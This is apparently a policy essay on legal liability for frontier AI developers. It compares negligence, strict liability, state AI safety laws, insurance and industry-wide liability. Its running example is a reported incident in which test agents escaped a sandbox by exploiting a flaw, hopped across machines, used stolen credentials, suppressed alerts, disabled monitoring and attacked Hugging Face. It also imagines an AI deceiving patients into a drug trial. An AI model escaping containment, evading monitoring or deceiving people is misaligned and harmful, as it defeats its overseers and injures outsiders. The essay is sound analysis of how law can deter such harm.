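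Society loses from this when the activity is worth much more to the public than to the firm. A developer's model might be so limited that the $100 million safeguard would not reduce its 1% annual chance of a $5 billion accident. If courts wrongly blame the developer for one accident in five, it expects to pay $10 million a year, the same as the careful developer in the earlier example. The model brings society $100 million of benefits a year, but the developer captures only $8 million of them. It will therefore cancel the model, even though the annual benefits exceed the expected harm by $50 million. The developer would have gone ahead if a regulator had first found the safeguard unnecessary and courts had to respect that finding.

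The amount of protection should depend on how reliable the regulator is and how much harm its mistakes do. If the regulator never mistakes an unsafe firm for a safe one, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would give approved firms complete immunity. If it sometimes does, they would still give immunity where an unsafe firm that skips the precaution does more good than harm. Otherwise compliance should only reduce damages, so that some unsafe firms stay out of the market. They suggest that immunity might be efficient for vaccines but not for airplanes. The US Supreme Court has also treated industries differently, holding in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval blocks certain suits over medical devices, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that it does not block a suit over a drug's inadequate warning label.

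One condition of the argument may well hold for AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that users may capture most of the economic value of frontier AI, because competition limits what developers can charge. But the argument also depends on a regulator that can tell a safe developer from an unsafe one, and no American state examines and certifies frontier models. Immunity in return for publishing the required documents would protect careless developers as well as careful ones.

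*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, under government oversight, examine and certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse of models. That protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, since no customer was involved.

Shavell's model suggests a more basic objection to giving immunity to firms that comply. A low minimum is tolerable only because liability pushes the dangerous firms above it. With immunity, no firm in his example would have a reason to spend more than the required $70. A legislature that offered immunity would therefore need a stricter standard, and that standard would have to be right for every firm. He notes that American law has generally treated regulations as minimum requirements, so complying with them doesn't excuse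 a firm from paying for harm.

### What the law requires now

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around safety frameworks, documents that explain how a developer identifies and manages its most serious risks.

California's SB 53, the first of the three, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but most of its duties fall on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models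 they use internally and report any "critical safety incident". The law forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report dangers.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but gives developers less time to report incidents. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office and share the cost of running it. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. From 2028 it will require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result.

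The European Union's AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. It adds others for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of those models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

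| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk |
| Revenue threshold for the fullest duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
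| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states may in effect be setting a national standard. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. OpenAI has endorsed the approach under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

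Each state law lets developers set their own standard for sandbox security in a framework, and penalizes those that don't follow their framework. The penalties are small. If a developer's framework promises the $100 million safeguard, the developer saves $100 million by leaving it out and pays $1 million in penalties, assuming the state is certain to find out and counts one violation a year. Under the European formula, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could owe $600 million, so leaving out the safeguard would lose money on average if the chance of getting caught exceeded one in six. At present, the American laws can do more to inform the public than to deter developers.

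All three state laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, and none protects a compliant developer from other suits. The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies. OpenAI can therefore cite its compliance with SB 53 as evidence that it took care, but not as a complete defense against California's lawsuit.

### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

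SB 53 faced its first serious test within seven months, and the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The state concluded that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and the result is death or injury
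- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm, where "catastrophic" refers to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and the result is death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

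OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered physical injury, and no report puts the damage close to $1 billion. That leaves deception as the only category that could apply. KQED overstates the exclusion when it writes that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion covers only deception, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. By OpenAI's account, the models found an unknown flaw in the only service connecting the sandbox to the outside, then moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet.

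A lawyer could argue that this subverted OpenAI's controls outside any evaluation designed to test for deception. It is less clear whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer. The agents impersonated others and used stolen credentials, but the statute concerns deception against OpenAI, and much of that conduct targeted Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and that conduct seems closer to the statute's definition.

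SB 53 mostly requires reports after a disaster, which weakens the best argument for the law. A regulator can make up for its lack of knowledge only by learning from many small failures across the industry. Under SB 53, a developer could lose control of its agents every week and owe the state no incident report, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed modest and the agents didn't deceive the developer. If developers had to report every escape from a test environment, including harmless ones, the state would learn much more and the burden would be small.

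At least one part of SB 53 covers the attack. Large developers' frameworks must address the risk that models used internally will get around oversight, and a developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law even if no one is hurt. California says that OpenAI violated its internal policies. If those policies were part of the published framework, SB 53 would allow a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the UCL.

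### Regulating firms or regulating activities

A common rule can apply to an activity, such as training a large model, or to a type of company. Officials can also name individual companies and regulate everything they do. Financial regulators have argued about this choice for more than a decade.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council may designate a financial company that isn't a bank for Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards if the company's failure could threaten the whole financial system. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital.

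MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down its designation. She held that the council had departed from its own guidance by assuming that MetLife would get into trouble without assessing how likely that was. The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in 2018. GE Capital got out of its designation by selling so much of its business that the council no longer considered it a threat. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

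In December 2019 the council adopted guidance under which it would first ask existing regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurred, and would designate a company only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs. In November 2023 the council dropped both that order of preference and the requirement to weigh costs and benefits. The change made designation easier in principle, but the council had not designated another nonbank company by the end of 2025. That December its chairman, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, called for it to give more weight to economic growth. This makes a new designation unlikely, although Congress has left the council's power to make one in place.

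MetLife's case suggests that naming companies has some of the drawbacks of suing them. Officials have to justify choosing each company, and the company can spend years contesting the decision. But GE Capital's response shows an advantage of naming, which is that a company can escape the burden by becoming less dangerous.

SB 53's duties apply automatically to any developer that crosses its thresholds, so no official has to decide whether OpenAI is more dangerous than Google. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would move further toward regulating companies. It argues that a company is a more stable target for regulation than a model, because the frontier moves constantly and developers now improve models substantially after the initial training. The July attack supports this view. It happened during internal testing, so a rule that applied only to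 released products would not have covered it.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something closer to a licence, under which only developers that submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. Governments could also make access to the most advanced chips depend on taking part. This would give regulators much more power than a $1 million penalty does, because a developer without chips can't train its next model, but it would also make regulators' mistakes more harmful.

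Rules for large companies miss small ones, and the legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose catastrophic risks. If training becomes cheap enough, the next dangerous model could come from a company with $50 million in revenue. SB 53's fullest duties would not apply to that company, and the threat of damages would do little to restrain it because it would be the least able to pay for an accident.

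### Ignorance, age and influence

*From Turing to Tomorrow* argues that governments can set principles that developers must meet without prescribing how. This is its answer to the usual objection to regulation, that officials know less than the companies they regulate. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

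Both answers leave much of the standard to the developers. SB 53 sets no minimum for how demanding a framework must be, so the safest legal strategy is to promise little. An auditor in Illinois who checks whether a developer kept its promises won't necessarily solve this problem. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that the regular risk summaries could become a formality, since large developers must file them even when nothing has changed.

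A regulator can require a few cheap precautions of every developer without knowing the best design for a sandbox. It could require developers to monitor agents during tests, investigate signs of escape and warn the owners of any system that an agent enters. Shavell's model supports this sort of minimum, and courts could still hold a developer liable for doing only the minimum when its circumstances called for more.

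Rules also go out of date. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, feared that its computing threshold would come to cover routine models while missing small, efficient ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) extends the criticism to nearly every major AI law, arguing that these laws assume models improve mainly through ever larger initial training runs. SB 53 partly addresses this by also counting the computing power used in later training. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. New York's office has broader power to write rules itself. The negligence standard doesn't need such updates, because what counts as "reasonable care" changes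 with the technology.

Large companies also influence the rules that govern them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. New York cut the maximum penalties in its law from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million before they took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState notes that both states dropped audit requirements. Expertise is scarce enough that people move between policy work and industry. By Ziosi's account, one writer of *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

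The heaviest duties in the state laws exempt any developer with less than $500 million in revenue. So far, then, there is little sign of big companies using regulation to burden smaller competitors, which people who worry about industry influence often predict. The lobbying seems instead to have produced weak rules for the large developers themselves. If so, OpenAI's request for a stronger law is worth taking up, and California has little reason to drop its lawsuit while it waits for one.

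## The case for making firms pay without proof of fault

Negligence suits and safety rules both require outsiders to decide how much care a developer should take. Strict liability avoids this decision because the court asks only who caused the harm and how much harm there was.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued since early 2024 that developers of advanced AI should be liable without proof of fault. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he expects negligence to be extremely hard to prove, because the plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. If the developer's engineers can't explain why an agent misbehaved, an outside expert will struggle to say what the engineers should have done.

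Strict liability also gives the developer a reason to take precautions that no court would think to ask about. Suppose that a closer review of test logs would cost $5 million a year and prevent $10 million of expected harm. Under negligence, if a court looks only at the sandbox, a developer with a good sandbox gains nothing from the review, whereas a strictly liable developer saves $10 million in expected damages.

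### Counting the harm that careful firms cause

Strict liability also affects how much business a firm does. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of taxi drivers. Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they still occasionally hit. Fares cover the cost of running the taxis but not the cost of the injuries, so people take too many rides and too many accidents happen. Under strict liability, drivers raise their fares by the expected cost of the injuries, and people take fewer rides.

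In the running example, the developer causes $50 million of expected harm a year even with the safeguard. Suppose this harm comes from 1,000 tests of its agents, each causing $50,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer will run a test that is worth only $20,000 to it, since it won't have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, it will skip that test. Courts can't easily get the same result under negligence because, as Weil points out, current law does not count declining to build an AI system as a reasonable precaution.

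Shavell assumed that trials cost nothing and that courts can recognize due care, so this argument doesn't depend on the cost of proving negligence. Someone who trusts judges to assess a sandbox could still prefer strict liability. The taxi example assumes that pedestrians can do little to protect themselves. Shavell shows that when victims can also prevent accidents, no liability rule based on care and harm gives both sides the right incentives to limit their activity. Hugging Face could presumably have improved its own security, but OpenAI had far more control over whether the agents got out.

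A more serious problem is that a developer may earn little of the value it creates. The model in the earlier example is worth $100 million a year to society but only $8 million to its developer, which would cancel it if held strictly liable for the $50 million of expected harm. If every competitor faced the same liability, developers might be able to raise their prices, as the taxi drivers do. But they couldn't charge people who benefit indirectly, such as patients who recover because a model helped discover a drug.

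### A higher threshold with less to prove

Victims have less to prove under strict liability, but that doesn't always make it the stronger deterrent. Let *s* be the chance that, after an accident, they establish that the developer caused it and collect in full. Without the $100 million safeguard, a strictly liable developer expects to pay *s* × $200 million a year. With the safeguard it still expects to pay *s* × $50 million. The safeguard therefore saves it

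*s* × $150 million,

and it buys the safeguard only if *s* is at least two thirds.

The threshold under negligence was only one half because a careful developer owes nothing, so the safeguard saves it the whole expected payment. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves a developer only three quarters of its expected payment, the same as under negligence if the court always mistook care for carelessness.

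In a negligence case, however, victims have to prove both causation and fault. Their chance of success, *q*, is the chance of proving causation multiplied by the chance of then proving fault.

| Chance of proving causation (*s*) | Chance of then proving fault | Chance of winning a negligence suit (*q*) | Safeguard under negligence? | Safeguard under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 36% | No | Yes |
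| 90% | 80% | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 54% | Yes | No |
| 40% | 90% | 36% | No | No |

Strict liability is the better deterrent when causation is much easier to prove than fault, as in the top row. The Hugging Face attack looks like such a case, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents carried it out, while experts could argue for years about whether the sandbox was good enough. Negligence works better in the third row. Neither rule works in the bottom row, which includes the hospital with the erased logs. Legislators could also keep negligence and use presumptions and disclosure duties to make fault easier to prove.

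### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

American law already imposes strict liability for some dangers. As Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, someone whose dynamite or pet tiger harms a neighbor has to pay even if he took reasonable precautions. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

Courts can impose liability without proof of fault for "abnormally dangerous activities". Under the American Law Institute's most recent summary of the law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. California and many other states still use an older list of six factors, which also covers whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs its danger. Judges, not juries, usually decide whether an activity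 qualifies.

OpenAI's main objection to California's lawsuit supports the argument for including frontier AI. If every major lab struggles to control its agents, reasonable care may not be enough to remove the danger. To the extent that this weakens the charge of negligence, it strengthens the case for strict liability. The nonprofits suing five developers make a similar claim in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which alleges that the developers know of no reliable way to control their systems. As for common usage, many people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, and fewer still run hacking tests on models without their usual protections.

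The requirement of physical harm is a bigger obstacle. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and a court might not count stolen data or compromised accounts as physical damage. A judge might also doubt that the risk is "highly significant" when the worst predicted accidents have never happened, whereas courts had seen many accidents with dynamite.

A well-known 1990 federal case suggests another objection to strict liability. An appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had shipped a toxic chemical by rail through the Chicago area, where a tank car leaked. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that negligence law was adequate because careful handling could have prevented the leak. OpenAI could make the same argument about its sandbox, and California's complaint would help it, because the state alleges that proper safeguards and monitoring were missing. A plaintiff may plead negligence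 and strict liability as alternatives, but evidence that a cheap fix would have worked strengthens the negligence claim and weakens the case for strict liability.

A court therefore seems more likely to apply the label to testing unprotected models than to AI development in general, and more likely to do so after an accident has injured people, which would be late for deterrence. A legislature could impose strict liability in advance. Weil sees this as an advantage over courts, which can't announce their policies before they have a case.

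Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes special statutes for new technologies. He argues that such rules go out of date, that large companies influence them, and that the general principles of tort law have coped with new inventions for centuries. The last argument is stronger against a strict liability statute for AI than against a judge who extends the dynamite rule, because that rule is itself one of those general principles.

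### Developers that cannot pay

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mostly to fill gaps until regulators act. The best reason to side with them is that the harm may exceed what a developer can pay, and the threat of liability beyond that amount does not deter it.

Suppose that victims can always prove causation, but the developer can lose at most *A* dollars. Under strict liability, the safeguard lowers the developer's yearly chance of losing *A* from 4% to 1%, which saves it 3% × *A*. That covers the safeguard's $100 million cost only if *A* is at least about $3.3 billion. Under negligence, if victims can also always prove fault, the safeguard lowers that chance from 4% to zero. This saves the developer 4% × *A*, which covers the cost if *A* is at least $2.5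 billion. A developer with $3 billion to lose would therefore buy the safeguard under negligence but not under strict liability.

For much larger accidents, strict liability gives developers enough incentive to take precautions only if they are much richer. Suppose another safeguard also costs $100 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. It prevents $400 million of expected harm a year, four times its cost. But a strictly liable developer would buy it only if it had at least $125 billion to lose.

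Firms in other industries seem to behave this way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence from environmental law. One study it relies on, by Judson Boomhower, examined a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially, and much of their output moved to larger companies with better records. An older study by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies multiplied in hazardous industries as liability grew, apparently because large companies were shifting dangerous work to them to avoid liability. A rich AI developer might similarly leave its riskiest tests to a small contractor.

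Trout asks whether developers could pay $20 billion, which he estimates is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Smaller startups probably couldn't, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors. His figures date from 2025, and both companies have grown a great deal since, so a $20 billion judgment is probably less of a threat to them now, though a $500 billion one would still be a serious threat.

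Anthropic similarly warns prospective shareholders in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But the claim about capacity is plausible. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and the $500 billion catastrophe would use up nearly half of it.

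Insurance has already fallen short on a smaller scale. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that the company has promised some indemnities with no upper limit. OpenAI may have had as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to Semafor, although sources disagreed about the figure.

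### Making developers buy insurance

The usual answer to the judgment-proof problem is compulsory insurance. Under strict liability alone, a developer with $1 billion would not buy the original safeguard, because the safeguard would save it only $30 million a year. If the law required the developer to carry $5 billion of cover, an insurer that breaks even would charge $200 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million with it. The developer would then buy the safeguard to save $150 million a year in premiums.

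This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard. If it can't, it will charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and neither will have a reason to spend $100 million. The insurer therefore has to judge how much care the developer took, which is the question strict liability was supposed to avoid. But an insurer is better placed than a jury to judge this, because it can inspect the sandbox before an accident, demand records as a condition of cover, and refuse to insure a developer that won't cooperate.

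A company can also become more careless when someone else will pay for its accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. Trout argues that this is most likely for rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers can punish a company for a faulty product by buying elsewhere, but a stranger whose network an agent wrecks cannot. His examples, published seven months before the Hugging Face attack, include a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes.

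Insurers in other fields have a mixed record. Car insurers jointly paid for a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that cyber insurers steered hacked companies toward lawyers, who often kept investigators from writing down what had gone wrong for fear that victims would use it in court. Strict liability might reduce this secrecy because, as Trout notes, companies have less to gain from legal maneuvering when fault doesn't matter. Companies would still have a reason to hide evidence about who caused the attack.

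Trout doubts that solving the judgment-proof problem with ordinary insurance would make the largest developers much more careful, since they can already pay for any accident that insurers would cover. He expects insurers to help more by correcting overconfidence and funding safety research that no developer would pay for alone. In his preferred design, a few major developers would have to insure against catastrophes through a single specialized insurer, ideally one they own together, and none could insure itself through a subsidiary. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion, although he says the company did not pay for the research.

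Insurers may not want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they seem ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from general business policies because they consider the risks too broad and obscure to price. EconoFact adds that they lack reliable data on past losses. Start-ups are competing to help them price the risk, according to a post for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, by an employee of one of the start-ups. But if no insurer will sell a policy, a requirement to buy one amounts to a ban. Some supporters of the requirement would accept that. Weil wants to allow training and deployment only when a developer can persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy.

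Even a willing insurer would have little effect on the largest risks. If a developer carried the full $20 billion of cover, the second safeguard would lower its premium by only $16 million a year, far less than the $100 million the safeguard costs.

### Borrowing from nuclear power

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst possible reactor accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes the act as capping what the industry owes for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) considers strict liability and pooled insurance of this kind as possible models for AI.

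Today the scheme has two layers. Each plant's operator buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident. With about 95 reactors, they could raise roughly $15 billion. Congress would have to deal with any harm beyond that. After the most serious accidents, operators also give up the defense that they were not at fault.

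Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the scheme to frontier AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. He argues that the cap need not encourage carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay and a legal cap well above that limit is an improvement. He doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would produce more care. Full cover up to $200 billion would lower the premium in the $500 billion example by $160 million a year, enough to pay for the safeguard. But in his later article, he expects insurers to sell only a tenth of that cover.

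Shared premiums could help fill the gap, but they change who has a reason to be careful. Suppose that five developers each insured themselves for $500 million and split any further loss equally. A $5 billion accident would then cost the developer responsible $1.4 billion, which is the first $500 million plus a $900 million share of the rest. The original $100 million safeguard would save that developer only $42 million a year, so the developer wouldn't buy it.

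The other four developers would together save $108 million a year if it did, so they would have good reason to insist on the safeguard, or even to pay for it. Something like this happened in nuclear power. Operators that use the industry's jointly owned insurer must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout notes that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

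AI developers may find it harder than nuclear utilities to police each other. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by letting each other's engineers look around their plants. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Five companies also can't spread a loss as thinly as the owners of 95 reactors can.

The nuclear scheme is also less tested than its supporters sometimes imply. The first layer covered the roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and operators have never had to pay the retrospective premiums. Tran also objects on political grounds that people may accept public support for vaccines or energy more readily than for private AI companies whose benefits to the public are less clear. An AI accident could also hurt people in dozens of countries, while an American insurance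 pool would be subject mainly to American courts.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

For harms that nobody could pay for, Weil would instead raise the damages for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that can't find enough volunteers for a risky drug trial, so it deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. The developer would compensate them and also pay punitive damages, to reflect the chance that such a system would have done something far worse.

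In his formula, a plaintiff's punitive damages are the product of three quantities:

- the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, estimated as of when the developer trained or deployed the system
- the plaintiff's own loss, as a share of all the compensable harm that the developer should have expected
- how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophe, relative to the average injury.

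The link between the injury and catastrophe is strong if precautions that halve the risk of the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and weak if they reduce the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth. A developer therefore gains little by preventing the embarrassing accident without reducing the underlying danger.

In the example of the $500 billion catastrophe, the expected harm without the second safeguard is $500 million a year. If a revealing but minor accident happens about once in ten years, the developer should pay $5 billion in punitive damages for each one. The safeguard cuts the expected harm to $100 million a year and the damages to $1 billion per accident. This lowers the developer's expected payments by $400 million a year, so it would buy the safeguard. The developer needs enough money to pay these damages, but not enough to pay for the catastrophe.

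But the result depends on how compensable harm is measured, and Weil is inconsistent about this. He defines it as the amount of harm expected in advance, then suggests that juries could add up the harm the system actually did. In this example, a jury that did so would award only $500 million. The developer would then expect to pay $50 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it, and the $40 million saving would be less than the safeguard's cost.

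If accidents that reveal the danger happened only once a century, the award for each would have to be $50 billion, and many developers would again be judgment-proof. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that give frequent warnings. In another post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are likely to come without warning. He also concedes that courts couldn't hold a leading developer responsible for the harm that results when its progress pushes competitors to move faster.

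Current American law would make such awards difficult. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil would have courts or legislatures change. The constitutional limit on their size would be harder to change. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the minor accident did $20 million of harm, a $5 billion award would be 250 times that amount.

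Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that juries' estimates of remote risks would vary wildly, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safeguards. He would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of experts about the chance of disaster. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward experts whose answers turned out to be more common than their colleagues had predicted. A fee may not encourage care, however, if it is poorly designed. The government once charged nuclear operators for covering their larger risks, but it based the charge only on each reactor's maximum power, so operators saved nothing by running a plant more carefully.

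A fee based on risk would not depend on a warning accident happening first or on collecting damages after a catastrophe, but officials would have to put a price on the danger in advance. Developers would pay the fee whether or not they ever harmed anyone, so it would work more like a tax than liability.

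## The case for making the industry answer together

Strict liability would not help the hospital whose network was wrecked by an unidentified agent, because with the logs gone, the hospital still couldn't prove which of the five developers ran the agent. Industry-wide liability is meant for cases like this. The term covers any rule that makes several firms pay for a harm without proof of which one caused it. Supporters argue that when several firms take the same risk, an innocent victim shouldn't bear the loss just because the evidence has disappeared.

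### Two hunters and one pellet

*Summers v. Tice*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1948, arose from a quail hunt. Harold Tice and his companion Simonson both fired at a bird that had flown between them and Charles Summers, although they knew where he was standing. A pellet lodged in Summers's eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The ordinary rule required Summers to prove that a particular defendant had more likely than not caused his injury. Each man was only 50% likely to have fired the pellet, so Summers would have lost against both under that rule.

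The court instead required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for all of the damage. The court reasoned that otherwise each man could escape liability by blaming the other.

Summers had already proved that both men were careless, and he had sued everyone who could have fired the shot. The hospital would likewise have to sue all five developers and prove that each was careless. If one had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing, and the court might not shift the burden of proof to the other four, because the careful developer's agent might have done the damage.

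### Blasting caps

A federal court in New York applied similar reasoning to a whole industry in *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972). Blasting caps, the detonators that set off dynamite, had injured thirteen children in ten states. An exploding cap often destroys the markings that identify its maker, so the families sued six manufacturers, which made up nearly the entire American industry, and their trade association.

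None of the manufacturers put warnings on individual caps. Their association counted accidents involving children, and by the families' figures there were 86 to 137 a year between 1955 and 1959. The families also alleged that the manufacturers had jointly considered warning labels, rejected them, and lobbied against laws that would have required them.

Judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the case, reasoning that firms that jointly control a risk can be jointly liable for it. The families could prove joint control by showing an explicit agreement, or parallel conduct that implied a tacit one. If nobody could identify the maker, showing that the companies had independently followed a common safety standard might also be enough. The families would still have to prove that each company had breached its duty and that the caps probably came from one of the six. If they did, each company would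 have to prove that it was not responsible.

Weinstein thought joint liability could be fair in an industry of five or ten producers but unreasonable in one with thousands. The frontier AI industry is closer to the first. But his decision only allowed the claims to continue and did not make the industry pay anyone. At least one claim later moved to a court in Montana, which considered it in *Lehtonen v. E. I. DuPont DeNemours & Co., Inc* (1975).

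### A drug with 200 makers

Neither rule worked for DES, a synthetic estrogen that doctors once prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer or precancerous growths, but only after ten years or more. By then, few could find out which company had made their mothers' pills. Every maker used the same formula, and pharmacists often dispensed whichever brand they had in stock.

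The Supreme Court of California decided *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) by four votes to three. About 200 companies had made DES and only five were involved in the appeal, so there was a real chance that none of the five had made the pills that harmed Judith Sindell. The majority therefore refused to apply the hunters' rule unchanged. It also rejected the blasting-cap theory, partly because there were too many makers and partly because federal regulators had shaped the industry's safety standards. The companies' reliance on one another's tests was a common business practice and did not prove a joint plan.

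The majority then created a new rule. If a victim sues the makers of a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a share of her damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California decided that one maker's 10% of the national market was not a substantial share. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), it held that a maker never owes more than its own share, even when other makers are not part of the case.

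Suppose that DES did $1 million of harm to each of 1,000 women, and that each woman sues the same three companies.

| | Market share | Pays in each case | Pays in all 1,000 cases | Harm its own pills did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | $400,000 | $400 million | About $400 million |
| Company B | 25% | $250,000 | $250 million | About $250 million |
| Company C | 10% | $100,000 | $100 million | About $100 million |
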